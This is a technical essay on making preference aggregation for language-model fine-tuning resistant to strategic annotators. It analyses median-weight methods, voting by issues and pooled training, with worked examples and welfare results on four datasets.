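The most formal policy could get a reward as low as −0.1, and the least formal as low as −0.3. A policy with a formality of 0 gets 0 whatever the true median is, so the method chooses that policy. It would choose the most formal policy if the whole median set were above zero, and the least formal if the whole set were below zero.

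This way of hedging depends on where the feature's zero is. If the developer scored formality from 0 to 1 instead, the same uncertainty would lead the method to make the model as informal as possible. The labels don't determine which scale to use. A developer could reasonably measure each feature from a default, such as the starting model's average level, so that the method falls back on that default under uncertainty.

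### How estimation error brings back a reason to lie

If the developer knew the weights exactly, every interval would be a single point and the method would be the majority vote from the previous section, which gives Ana no reason to lie.

Estimation error changes this. Suppose Ana's true weight on formality is 0.1, the same as her estimated weight. The policy above gives her a reward of 0. If she instead answers as someone with a weight of 0.5 would, her interval moves to 0.3 to 0.7, and the median set moves to the same range. The method then chooses the most formal policy, which gives her a true reward of 0.1. She gains by exaggerating a real preference so that the developer can't mistake its direction.

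Suppose each interval extends a distance w on either side of the estimate, and Ana's true weight is positive and inside her interval. Then she can gain at most 2w from such a lie. The upper end of the interval is already positive, so no lie can make it more useful to her, and a lie can help only if the lower end is at or below zero. In that case the interval contains both zero and her true weight, so her weight is at most 2w, the interval's length. The lie can at most raise the level of formality from 0 to 1, which gains her no more than her true weight. Under the same assumptions, anyone whose preference is stronger than 2w can't gain by lying.

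If each comparison is between a response with a formality of −1 and one with a formality of 1, and the annotator is nearly indifferent, then 100 comparisons give a 95 percent interval with w ≈ 0.2. With 10,000 comparisons, w ≈ 0.02. The largest possible gain falls from 0.4 to 0.04, so a hundred times as many comparisons make it ten times smaller. At one comparison a minute, 10,000 comparisons would take each annotator more than 160 hours. (A lie can gain more in the 5 percent of cases in which the interval misses the true weight, so a complete bound needs a small additional term.)

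For d features, Kleine Buening and colleagues state that annotator i's expected gain from lying is at most

constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

The paper usually shortens this bound to κᵢ√(d/n), leaving out the constant and the logarithm. Going from 100 to 10,000 comparisons again divides the bound by ten, whatever the values of d, k and δ. The bound grows with the number of features, d. With the 4,096 features of a small language model, an annotator would need to make about 820 times as many comparisons as with five features to get the same √(d/n), and κᵢ usually grows with d too.

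The constant can be large because it includes the factor 2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB), where L is the maximum length of a feature vector and B the maximum length of a weight vector. For weights like Ana's in the first section, (3, 1), and two features scored from 0 to 1, this factor is about 90. It comes from people with strong preferences. Someone who picks the careful answer 99 times out of 100 clearly prefers it, but the developer learns little about how strongly. The bound assumes that every comparison could be this uninformative, so the typical error should be smaller.

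### Coverage of policies nobody intended

The uniform policy coverage coefficient κᵢ measures how well the pairs shown to annotator i suit the task. A larger value means worse coverage.

For a policy with average features z, let S be the average of x xᵀ over the annotator's n pairs. The coverage of that policy is

√(zᵀ S⁻¹ z),

and κᵢ is its largest value over all policies the model could adopt. The same number has a more direct meaning. If an error in the estimated weights changes the predicted reward differences on the compared pairs by 1 on average (as a root mean square), the coverage is the most by which that error can change the predicted reward of the policy.

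Suppose Ana compares 100 pairs of responses. In 99 of them, one response is more cautious and the other is briefer, which gives a feature difference of (1, −1). In the remaining pair, one response is both more cautious and briefer, which gives a difference of (1, 1).

| Policy (caution, brevity) | Coverage with 99 pairs of the first kind and 1 of the second | Coverage with 50 of each |
|---|---|---|
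| (1, −1), cautious and long | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| (1, 1), cautious and brief | 10 | 1.4 |

The 99 pairs show how Ana trades caution against brevity, but only one pair shows how much she cares for the two together. If all her weights were too high by the same amount, the developer would hardly notice, so κ is 10 for this lopsided set. An even mix lowers κ to 1.4, which improves the bound as much as collecting about 50 times as many lopsided comparisons. Ana can't affect κ, because it depends on the pairs she sees and not on her answers.

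Suppose the best policy for the group is cautious and long, which the comparisons cover very well. Guarantees for learning from a fixed set of comparisons usually need good coverage of only the best policy. The guarantee against lying needs more, because strategyproofness has to hold whatever the other annotators answer, and their answers together with Ana's could lead to any corner of the box. The proof bounds the effect of estimation error on the reward of the resulting policy. Since that could be the policy with the worst coverage, the proof assumes that it is.

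Kleine Buening and colleagues note that a weaker guarantee needs less data. If honest reporting only has to be nearly optimal for each person when everyone else is honest, the comparisons need to cover just the policy that results from honest reports. A developer can't check this coverage in advance, because the policy isn't known until the labels have been collected, but can estimate it afterwards.

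### A lie that uses two features at once

The proof of the bound starts with the case where the developer knows Ana's weights exactly and has only confidence sets for everyone else's. In that case, she can't gain anything by lying, because the box lets her treat each feature separately. The proof then adds the uncertainty about her own weights, which brings in the term κᵢ√(d/n).

Unlike the box, the confidence sets don't keep the features separate. With two features, a confidence set is an ellipse, which doesn't include the corner where both weights take their worst values, and Ana can sometimes exploit this.

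Suppose detail and formality each range from −1 to 1, and the confidence sets are circles of radius 0.1. Ana's true weights are (0.5, 1), Ben's estimated weights are (1, 0.075) and Carol's are (−1, −1).

| Ana's report | Whose weight is the median on detail | Whose weight is the median on formality | Policy | Ana's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1), the truth | Ana's | Ben's | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
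| (1.5, 1), a lie | Ben's | Ben's | (1, 1) | 1.5 |

If Ana is honest, the median on formality could be anywhere from −0.025 to 0.175, independently of the median on detail. This range includes both negative and positive values, so the method sets formality to 0.

If Ana exaggerates her interest in detail, Ben becomes the median on both features and the median set is his circle. The policy (1, 0) then has a worst-case reward of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while (1, 1) has a worst-case reward of 1.075 − 0.141 = 0.934. The amount subtracted for (1, 1) is 0.141 rather than 0.2 because the estimates of Ben's two weights can't both be 0.1 too high at once. The method therefore chooses (1, 1), which raises formality to its maximum, as Ana wanted.

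More comparisons don't remove this incentive in the worst case. If the radius is 0.001 and Ben's estimated weight on formality is 0.00075, the same lie still raises Ana's reward by 1. Because ε-strategyproofness has to hold for every set of labels the others might produce, no bound that shrinks with n can hold for this version of the algorithm when there are two or more features. In practice the problem is probably rare, because it requires someone like Ben to be almost indifferent about a feature on which he has the deciding vote, and Ana to know it. If Ben's true weight is fixed and nonzero, enough comparisons will determine its sign, and Ana will no longer gain from lying.

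A simple repair is for the developer to give each annotator a separate confidence interval for each feature, so that the confidence sets are boxes too. Each feature is then decided independently, and the argument from two subsections earlier applies to each. An annotator's total gain is at most the sum of the intervals' lengths. If the compared pairs vary evenly in all directions, this sum is of the same order as κᵢ√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. This gives the guarantee that Kleine Buening and colleagues wanted, but for a slightly different algorithm.

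### How good the resulting policy is

The welfare theorem compares the policy π̂ with the policy π* that maximises average reward. If everyone is honest, the loss in welfare is, with high probability, at most of the order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

again leaving out logarithms. The second term is also multiplied by the coverage of π*, for whichever annotator's comparisons cover it worst.

The √(d/k) term arises because the method uses the median of the weights, while welfare depends on their mean. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the median and mean get closer as more annotators join. The k√(d/n) term comes from estimation error. They point out that every method loses at least on the order of √(d/n) in the worst case, so some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

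The factor k is harder to accept. Taken at face value, it means that adding annotators makes estimation errors worse unless each annotator also makes many more comparisons. The two terms are equal when n = k³, so with 100 annotators, each would have to make a million comparisons. The factor remains even when all k annotators have identical weights, although one would expect more people with the same opinion to help.

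The factor k comes from the way the proof adds up errors. The proof replaces the annotators' true weights with their estimates one person at a time and allows the median to move by that person's full error at each step, so the bound after k steps includes k errors. But if every annotator's estimated weight on formality is within 0.1 of the truth, the median of the estimates is within 0.1 of the true median, however many annotators there are. Applying this argument to each feature separately removes the factor k, though it can add a factor of about √d.

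In the proof, errors within one person's estimate can offset each other, so only the error in the reward of π* counts. This can fail when the median takes one feature from Ana's estimate and another from Ben's, because Ana's error on the first feature is no longer paired with her error on the second. It is therefore safer to require that the comparisons give accurate estimates for each feature than that they cover the best policy well.

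Annotators might still act on the small incentives to lie that remain. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the welfare bound still holds if each annotator's report is at least as good for them as any alternative, whatever the others do. Such a report never has the wrong sign on a feature. It may exaggerate, as Ana did with formality, but exaggeration makes the method less likely to leave a sign undecided when better data would have given the right one. The argument treats the features separately, so it too works better with separate intervals.

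The same bounds extend to models that make several decisions in a row, such as an agent that plans a trip. Annotators then compare two sequences of actions, and the features of a sequence are the sums of the features at each step. A policy's average features depend on the situations that its earlier actions lead to. The formulas keep their form, but the constant gets much worse because the product LB in the exponent becomes HLB, where H is the number of steps. If LB is 1, the factor is about 5 for a single step and about 22,000 for ten steps. The box condition also becomes harder to satisfy. An agent that asks for permission at the first step may never reach the situations in which it could have been brief, so its caution and brevity are linked even if they would be independent in a single answer.

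### What gets around the 1/k limit

For large numbers of annotators and comparisons, Kleine Buening and colleagues derive an approximation ratio of at least 1 − O(√(d/k)), ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as the best achievable welfare is positive and doesn't shrink. This bound approaches 1 as k grows, while the general limit of 1/k approaches 0.

Allowing small gains from lying explains little of this difference, because the method is exactly strategyproof when the weights are known. The box condition matters more because it excludes the cases used to prove the 1/k limit.

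Even with the box, the method can do poorly on welfare, as in the example where all three annotators preferred the opposite policy. The 1/k limit concerns the worst possible group of annotators. The welfare theorem instead assumes that the annotators' weights are independent draws from one distribution, and it relies on that assumption to rule out the bad groups.

### When the median and the mean disagree

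It doesn't rule them out. Suppose there is one feature, which the model can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Sixty percent of people give it a weight of −1 and 40 percent give it a weight of +3. The mean is

0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 3 = 0.6,

so the best policy sets the feature to 1 and has a welfare of 0.6. The median is −1, so the method sets the feature to −1 and gets a welfare of −0.6. The approximation ratio is −1.

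With few annotators, people with a weight of +3 may happen to make up a majority of the sample, and then the method chooses correctly. This becomes less likely as the number of annotators grows.

| Annotators | Chance that the median is −1 | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −0.12 |
| 11 | 75% | −0.30 |
| 101 | 98% | −0.57 |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | −0.60 |

These figures assume that the developer knows each annotator's weight exactly, so more comparisons or better coverage wouldn't help. In this example, consulting one annotator chosen at random would do better than consulting a thousand. The example satisfies all the theorem's stated conditions. The feasible set is a box, the weights are bounded and drawn independently, and the best welfare is positive and constant.

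The mistake is in a lemma about medians. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the weights have a sub-Gaussian distribution, meaning that weights far from the mean are rare. Every bounded distribution is sub-Gaussian. They argue that the median can be at least t below the mean only if at least half of the annotators are, and that this becomes very unlikely as k grows. The last step is valid only if each annotator has less than a one-half chance of being that far below the mean. Here 60 percent of people are 1.6 below the mean. Under a sub-Gaussian distribution, the chance can be one half or more when t is smaller than the standard deviation, which is about 2 here.

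If the distribution of weights on each feature is symmetric, its mean and median coincide and the theorem's conclusion is correct. Symmetry is more than the method needs, though. Under the box condition, only the signs matter. When each feature ranges from −1 to 1 and the weights are known, the loss in welfare is exactly

2 × (the sum of |mean weight| over the features on which the mean and the median have opposite signs).

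If 60 percent of people had a weight of −1 and the rest had +1, the mean would be −0.2 and the median −1. Despite this gap, the method would still choose correctly because both are negative. It fails when a minority cares enough to outweigh the majority. This could happen with a feature such as jokes about illness, which many users might mildly enjoy and a few might find very upsetting.

As with the refusal dial, a developer who knows about such a difference in advance can allow for it and keep the method strategyproof. In the 60/40 example, the supporters care three times as much as the opponents, so a vote with a threshold of one quarter would give the correct result.

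The paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later in 2025. Kleine Buening and colleagues still state in that version's abstract that the method converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of annotators and samples increase. The only assumptions they mention there are about policy coverage, not symmetric weights.

### Evidence beyond the theorems

The preprint by Kleine Buening and colleagues contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how much real annotators would gain by lying or how much welfare would be lost. It also doesn't explain how a developer would carry out the third and fourth steps at scale. The median set combines every possible pick from k confidence sets, and finding its least favourable member for each policy could be slow. If each feature has its own interval, the computation is trivial, because the developer needs only the medians of the lower and upper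 ends.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a platform that repeatedly asks workers how likely people are to prefer one response to another. In one of its benchmarks, the platform uses the median of the workers' answers. The paper proves that, even if every worker is honest, this benchmark's total loss can exceed that of always following the most accurate worker by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. For example, if the true probability is always 0.8 and three workers always report 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the platform uses 0.6 every time and never learns to rely on the third worker.

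In the 60/40 example, workers are estimating a common truth, and the median fails because it ignores how accurate each of them is. With Kleine Buening and colleagues' annotators, who have different preferences and aren't mistaken about them, the problem is that the median ignores how strong those preferences are. Weighting reports by accuracy or by strength of preference, the obvious remedy, causes trouble in both settings. Another benchmark in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* gives more weight to workers whose past answers proved accurate, which lets workers with strong preferences gain influence by exaggerating.

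## Voting on each comparison separately

Taking the median weight on each feature is strategyproof only if the model can set its features independently. Wojtowicz and colleagues remove that requirement by having annotators vote, in effect, on each choice the model makes between two options, such as two draft replies or two patients waiting for a kidney.

Suppose every query is like the question about painkillers, where the careful response A scores 0.6 higher on caution and 0.6 lower on brevity than the blunt response B.

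| | Weights (caution, brevity) | Reward of A minus reward of B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (3, 1) | 1.2 | A |
| Ben | (1, 2) | −0.6 | B |
| Carol | (5, 4) | 0.6 | A |

The median weights are (3, 2), which favour A. If Ben claims his weights are (1, 10), the medians become (3, 4) and the model gives B, as he wanted. A vote on the query itself goes to A by two to one, whatever weights Ben reports.

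### Impact vectors

Let x be the difference in features between the first and second option in a query. The deployed model has weights θ of its own and picks the first option with probability σ(θ · x), just as a person does under the Bradley–Terry model. Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise such a model by its impact vector:

ψ(θ) = the average over queries of (σ(θ · x) − 1/2) x.

A model's impact is its average feature vector minus that of a model that tosses a coin on every query, so the coin-tossing model has an impact of zero.

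If the model picks the first option with probability p instead of 1/2, annotator i's expected reward on that query changes by (p − 1/2)(θᵢ · x). Averaging over queries gives

welfare of annotator i = θᵢ · ψ(θ),

measured from the coin-tossing model. The impact vector therefore contains everything one needs to know about a model to work out its effect on each person. A model with Ana's weights, for example, picks A 77 percent of the time and has an impact of about (0.16, −0.16). Ana gains 0.32 from it, Carol gains 0.16 and Ben loses 0.16.

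Welfare is linear in the impact but not in the model's weights. Doubling the weights to (6, 2) raises the chance of A to 92 percent, so Ana's gain rises to 0.50 rather than doubling to 0.64. Choosing an impact first and then finding the weights is much easier. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this always works for impacts in the interior of the feasible set, the zonotope described earlier. Each of these impacts comes from exactly one weight vector, apart from changes in directions along which no query's options differ. Impacts on the edge belong to models that always choose the same option on some queries, and a developer can only approach these impacts by making the weights larger and larger.

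### Menus and votes

A strategyproof method in effect gives each annotator their favourite item from a menu that they can't change. Barberà's *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives* treats this as an alternative definition of strategyproofness. The two definitions are equivalent. If Ana already gets her favourite item from a fixed menu, a lie can only get her something else from the same menu. Conversely, under any strategyproof method, her menu is every impact she could obtain by some report. She must get the best item on it by reporting honestly, or she would lie.

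Voting on queries gives each annotator a separate menu for each query, just as a box in effect gave them one for each feature. Their choice on one query never limits their choice on another.

To state the rule in general, write each annotator's vote on a query as 1 for the first option or −1 for the second. A function f turns the votes into a number between −1 and 1, and the model picks the first option with probability (1 + f)/2. The function has to meet two conditions:

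- f never falls when somebody switches their vote to the first option.
- f is 1 if everyone votes for the first option and −1 if everyone votes for the second.

Majority voting meets both conditions, and so does taking the average vote. A developer can use different functions for different queries.

Any such method is strategyproof. Ana's welfare is the average over queries of

(1/2) × f × (θ_Ana · x),

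and she controls only her own votes. If she prefers the first option, θ_Ana · x is positive and she wants f to be as high as possible. Voting for the first option can't lower f, so she can't do better than that. If she prefers the second option, the same argument applies in reverse. Her honest weights produce the best vote on every query at once, so no other report can help her.

The method is also unanimous. If all annotators have the same weights, every vote goes the same way and the model always gives the option they all prefer.

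The proof holds for a feasible set of any shape. It also covers lies about a few selected comparisons, which Kleine Buening and colleagues leave out of their definition. No single false vote helps the person who casts it, so casting several doesn't help either.

Economists call this kind of rule voting by issues. Jennings and colleagues trace it to Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, and note that it is less practical than phantom votes on a line but extends to many dimensions. For the refusal dial, the issues would be whether to set it above 0, above 1, and so on up to 19. Taking a majority vote on each of these 20 issues would produce the median. The issues are linked, because a dial set above 7 is also above 5.

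Answers to separate queries don't have to be consistent in this way. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the three queries are equally common. No reward model can reproduce that cycle. But the three feature differences add up to zero, so following the votes would have an impact of zero, and everyone would do just as well with a coin toss. For example, compared with a coin toss, someone who values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0 gains half a unit on each of the first two queries and loses a whole unit on the third.

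### One model in place of a lottery

If f is the average vote, the model picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. On average, this amounts to a random dictatorship.

Because each interior impact has its own weight vector, a developer can build this lottery into one fixed model. In the example, A should win two thirds of the time. Weights of (0.58, −0.58) achieve this, because θ · x is then about 0.69 and σ(0.69) is about 2/3. With many kinds of query, the developer averages the annotators' ideal impacts and finds the weights that produce that average. If the average lies on the edge of the feasible set, the developer can choose weights that come as close to it as they like.

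The single model matches the lottery's average effect, but it may answer particular queries differently. In the cycle, for example, two thirds of voters prefer A to B, yet the single model picks each half the time. The guarantee applies to annotators who care about the whole mix of queries, so one who cares only about queries like this could do better or worse than under the lottery.

### Ordinary pooled training as a vote

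A developer can fit this model's weights with ordinary logistic regression, using the share of votes for the first option as each query's label. The standard pipeline does almost exactly this when it pools everyone's labels and fits one reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled training is therefore strategyproof under certain conditions.

Let μ be the share of labels on a query that favour the first option. At the fitted weights θ̂, the slope of the loss is zero, so

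the average over queries of (σ(θ̂ · x) − μ) x = 0.

If the model meets the same mix of queries in use as in training, it follows that

ψ(θ̂) = the average over queries of (μ − 1/2) x.

The right side is the impact of a procedure that answers each query with the label of one annotator, drawn at random from those who labelled it. If annotators always pick the option they prefer, μ is a share of votes. Pooled training then has the same effect as voting by issues, and nobody can gain by lying. If every annotator also labels the same share of each kind of query, the result is a random dictatorship.

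The developer uses the fitted rewards differently here than in the earlier example, where an annotator buried A to make B win the pooled fit, so the two results only seem to contradict each other. Both describe the same fitted rewards, because Halpern and colleagues derive the Borda ranking from the same condition on the slope.

Suppose the model from that example now answers two-way queries, with all six pairs of responses equally common. The third annotator ranks the responses B, A, C, D, but falsely reports B, C, D, A. As before, 5 percent of labels are reversed at random.

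| Pair, with the response the third annotator prefers first | Chance of the preferred response, honest | Chance after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| B or A | 37% | 59% |
| A or C | 93% | 67% |
| A or D | 99% | 87% |
| B or C | 89% | 75% |
| B or D | 98% | 91% |
| C or D | 88% | 77% |

By lying, the annotator gets B instead of A more often, but gets worse answers on the other five pairs. Over all six pairs, B appears exactly as often as before, A appears less often, and C and D, which the annotator likes less, appear more often. On average, this model matches the strategyproof Borda lottery from the section on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

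Small changes to how the developer uses the model make the same lie profitable:

- If the model always gives the higher-scoring option instead of sampling, the lie switches its answer from A to B on the first pair and changes nothing else.
- If users only ever ask for a choice between A and B, the annotator gets the improvement in the first row and never pays for it in the others.
- If the model samples from all four responses with probabilities proportional to exp(r), the chance of B rises from about 35 to 47 percent, which benefits an annotator who likes only B.

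The result therefore has little relevance to an ordinary chatbot, which draws from an enormous set of possible responses and whose training pushes it strongly towards high scores. It applies better to a system that chooses between two options at a time and samples its choice. But developers of such systems might be reluctant to sample, because few hospitals, for example, would want a program that gives a kidney to the lower-scoring patient a third of the time.

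### When labels are noisy

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of labels each option receives depends on both which option people prefer and how strongly they prefer it, so people can again shift the result in their favor by exaggerating.

If Ana, Ben and Carol answer the painkiller query honestly, they pick A with probabilities of 77, 35 and 65 percent, and the trained model picks it 59 percent of the time. The model picks A 64 percent of the time if Ana answers as though her weights were twice as large, and 67 percent if she always picks A. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that overstating one's preferences in this setting always benefits the person who does it. A larger exaggeration is always slightly better, so there is no best lie.

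The possible gain is small, though. On a query where the two options differ by t units of reward for Ana, an honest answer goes the wrong way with probability 1/(1 + e^t). With k annotators who label equally often, removing that chance of error gains her

(1/k) × t/(1 + e^t),

which is never more than 0.28/k. A strong preference leaves her little to exaggerate, and a weak one leaves her little to gain. Pooled training in this setting is therefore ε-strategyproof with ε = 0.28/k, whatever the annotators' weights. With 100 annotators, nobody can gain more than 0.0028. This is small partly because each annotator has so little influence to begin with. Ana still has a reason to exaggerate, since always picking A nearly doubles what her labels contribute to her own welfare.

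The incentive also fades as annotators become more decisive. Multiply everyone's reward differences by η when they answer, so that a larger η means fewer wavering answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues bound the distance between the trained model's impact and that of the random dictatorship by

(average length of x) × (average over annotators of e^(−ηmᵢ)),

where mᵢ is the smallest difference in reward that annotator i sees between the two options in any query. For Ana on the painkiller query, the chance of picking B falls from 23 percent at η = 1 to 2.7 percent at η = 3 and 0.25 percent at η = 5.

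The bound is less useful for a large and varied set of queries, because almost everyone will be nearly indifferent about some of them, which makes mᵢ close to zero. Near-ties matter less to the annotator, though. If there are many of them, the gain from exaggerating is roughly proportional to 1/η², so annotators who are twice as decisive have about a quarter as much to gain.

### Is a decisive answer a lie?

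The developer asked Ana which response she prefers, and she prefers A, so every label she gives is true if she always picks A. But she is misreporting under the definition that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, because an honest annotator would pick B 23 percent of the time.

Whether Ana is being dishonest depends on why she wavers. If she sometimes picks B because she is tired or reads too quickly, taking more care makes her labels more accurate, and it would be odd to call that dishonest. If she wavers because the responses seem almost equally good to her, perfectly consistent labels hide that, and the developer might want to know it.

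The effect of exaggeration on the group also varies. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the same option, by half a unit of reward. With honest labels, the model picks it only 62 percent of the time, because the sampling reproduces the annotators' hesitation. If they all exaggerate, the model picks it nearly every time and everyone is better off. But suppose nine people prefer the first option by one unit and the tenth prefers the second by ten. With honest labels, the model picks the first option 66 percent of the time. If everyone exaggerates, it does so 90 percent of the time, and the tenth person loses more than the other nine gain together.

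A developer who mainly wants to remove the incentive can ask annotators for their considered favourite, or repeat each question and keep each person's most frequent answer. Annotators who answer decisively are then doing what the developer asked. Both approaches lose information about strength of preference, but so does any method based on votes.

People may already be fairly decisive on some tasks. In the kidney data that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, 23 percent of the comparisons repeated a question the same person had already seen, and people answered differently on only 6.9 percent of these repeats.

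### Losses on four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much welfare a random dictatorship would lose on four datasets of real preferences. In the first, respondents chose which of two patients should receive a kidney transplant. In the second, 19 people involved with a charity called 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices about who should get a food donation. The third comes from Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose which of two groups to save in trolley problems. The fourth, Community Alignment, contains choices between language model responses, and the analysis covers the 2,387 annotators who made at least 20 choices.

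For each person, the researchers fitted a weight vector to that person's choices, and then calculated the welfare that different models would produce.

| Dataset | Features | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin | Accuracy of fitted weights on unseen choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
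| Food donation | 7 | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

Each loss is a fraction of the best possible improvement over a model that decides by coin toss. The majority margin is the difference between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, so a margin of 0.66 means a typical split of 83% to 17%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe these losses as limited, which is fair compared with the worst case, where the loss has no useful bound, but a 42 percent loss is still large. Pooled training has the same effect as a random dictatorship when annotators are decisive and label equally often, so it would have the same losses if it were used to answer two-way queries.

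They attribute the limited losses partly to the kind of disagreement in the data. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agree on whether a feature is good or bad but disagree about how much it matters. In the other two, people often disagree about both. This doesn't explain the order of the losses, because the food data show a larger loss than Community Alignment. People who agree on which features are good can still disagree about choices, as Ana and Ben do about A and B even though both like caution and brevity. The majority margin, which measures disagreement about actual choices, predicts the order correctly.

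On each query, a random dictatorship sides with the minority with probability equal to the minority's share of voters. If margins were unrelated to stakes, it would therefore lose at least 34 percent on the kidney data and 59 percent on the trolley problems. The actual losses are much lower, so margins must be wider on the queries where more is at stake.

A majority vote on each query would also be strategyproof, but the researchers didn't test one. It would lose nothing on queries where the majority prefers the option with the higher average reward, but would do worse than a random dictatorship on the other queries. Its loss could be anywhere from zero to twice the figure in the table, depending on how common those other queries are.

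The figure for the trolley problems is the least reliable. The fitted weights correctly predicted only 60 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probabilities calculated from the weights were less accurate overall than giving every choice even odds. Errors in the weights can make people seem to disagree more than they do, which would inflate the loss.

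Some annotators' losses also don't show up in the averages. On Community Alignment, a random dictatorship, pooled training and the model that maximises average welfare would each leave some annotators worse off than a coin-tossing model would. Of the three, the random dictatorship spreads welfare most evenly at high levels of decisiveness. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested models that maximise welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. These protect the people who would otherwise lose most, but they lower average welfare. The developer also has to rely on people's reported weights to decide who needs protection, so annotators could misreport to get it, as they can under MaxMin-RLHF.

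None of the participants knew of a rule they might try to manipulate, so the data show the downside of strategyproofness but not how much lying it would prevent.

### What the developer has to know

The theorem assumes that the developer knows how each annotator would vote on every query the model will face. In practice, the developer has to predict most votes from weights fitted to other comparisons. An annotator's answer to one question then affects their predicted votes on others, which can bring back the small reasons to lie described in the previous section. If the features leave out something an annotator cares about, some predicted votes would be wrong even with perfect data, and the annotator might gain by changing their answers to correct those predictions.

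Wojtowicz and colleagues checked whether linear rewards were too simple by adding the square of each feature. This clearly improved predictions only on the kidney data, where accuracy rose from 87.8 to 89.1 percent. If preferences were quadratic, treating them as linear would have reduced welfare by about 1 percent there and by at most 4 percent on the other datasets. For the trolley problems, they also tried adding every product of two features, which made predictions slightly worse. But each person made so few choices that a more complicated reward might fit badly even if it were correct.

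These tests keep the list of features fixed. The guarantees apply exactly if training only adjusts a linear layer on top of a fixed representation. If training also changes the representation, as it usually does with language models, the guarantees hold only approximately.

To build the votes into a single model, the developer also needs to know how common each kind of query will be. If users' questions change after training, pooled training can become manipulable, as the case with only A and B showed. A system that stored each annotator's weights separately and held a new vote on each query would avoid this problem, because each vote is strategyproof however often the query comes up. But it would have to consult every set of weights, or a random one, each time it answered.

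## Real annotators, payments and weaker guarantees

The theorems assume that annotators know what they want, understand how their answers affect the model and care about the result. A contractor paid by the task may not meet any of these conditions. Developers have little reason to explain how they combine labels, the contractor may never use the finished model, and one annotator among hundreds barely affects it. If most annotators are like this, careless labels are a bigger worry than strategic ones.

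But annotators need very little knowledge to exaggerate. In pooled training for two-way choices, an annotator who always picks their favourite benefits no matter what the others do, as the previous section showed. They only need to guess that the model will move towards the responses they pick.

Some people who give feedback also care about the result. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better, and that user will probably keep using the model. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies such comparisons as a source of training data. Volunteers who join a project to influence a model's values have an even clearer motive to answer strategically, and an organised group can change a result that one person couldn't. In the painkiller example, 56 percent of the pooled labels favoured the careful response A. Suppose a fifth of the annotators would honestly pick A 35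 percent of the time, as Ben does, but agree never to pick it. A's share then falls to 49 percent, and the fitted reward is higher for B.

### Evidence of strategic answers

Researchers offer mostly indirect evidence of strategic feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues motivate their work with a hypothetical case in which annotators misreport their preferences to reinforce narratives they favour. Hao and Duan, in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cite real cases of weather forecasters overstating the chance of rain and of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lying about their background or the devices they own to get better-paid work.

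The Mechanical Turk workers wanted the job, and forecasters may overstate rain because people resent getting wet more than carrying an umbrella needlessly. Neither group is misreporting a preference to get a model they like better. The contractor in the first section, who sometimes chose the worst output on purpose, was sabotaging the training. So the argument that annotators will lie strategically rests more on their incentives than on observed behaviour.

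Labels alone can hardly show whether annotators are lying, because in the model used by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a liar answers exactly as an honest person with different weights would. A developer could learn more by telling a random half of the annotators how their answers will shape the model, then comparing the two halves.

Filters for careless answers don't solve this problem and can create another. Cai and Li propose showing users one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If people in general prefer the stronger model's reply with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

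1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

An attentive user has η = 1, and a user who clicks at random has η = 0. The method estimates η from each user's choices and keeps only the labels of attentive users. But if the weaker model writes shorter replies, an attentive user who likes brevity might pick each model half the time. The filter would then treat this user as careless and discard their labels. In their main analysis, Cai and Li rule out such users by assuming that μ is the same for everyone.

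### Labels with no preference behind them

An annotator may also have no preference to report. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets in which people scored responses or prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person judged two very similar items, the scores were at least 15 points apart in 20 percent of cases in one dataset and 36 percent in the other. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two wordings of the same request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

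The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave conflicting scores to the same response. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They picked these cases for their conflicting scores, so the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

Dropping the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the filter made the group's judgments stricter. It is less clear whether it made them more accurate. Someone who scores nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

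People without a preference have no reason to lie, but their labels still count. Suppose that of 101 annotators voting on a feature, 13 favour it, 8 oppose it, and 80 have no preference and answer at random. The 8 opponents then win 29 percent of the time, even though the vote is strategyproof and nobody has lied. Whoever writes the question may decide the result if its wording influences the 80.

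Removing inconsistent annotators also gives people a new reason to misreport. Someone who wants a strict model can avoid being removed by giving every borderline prompt the same high score.

### Language models as annotators

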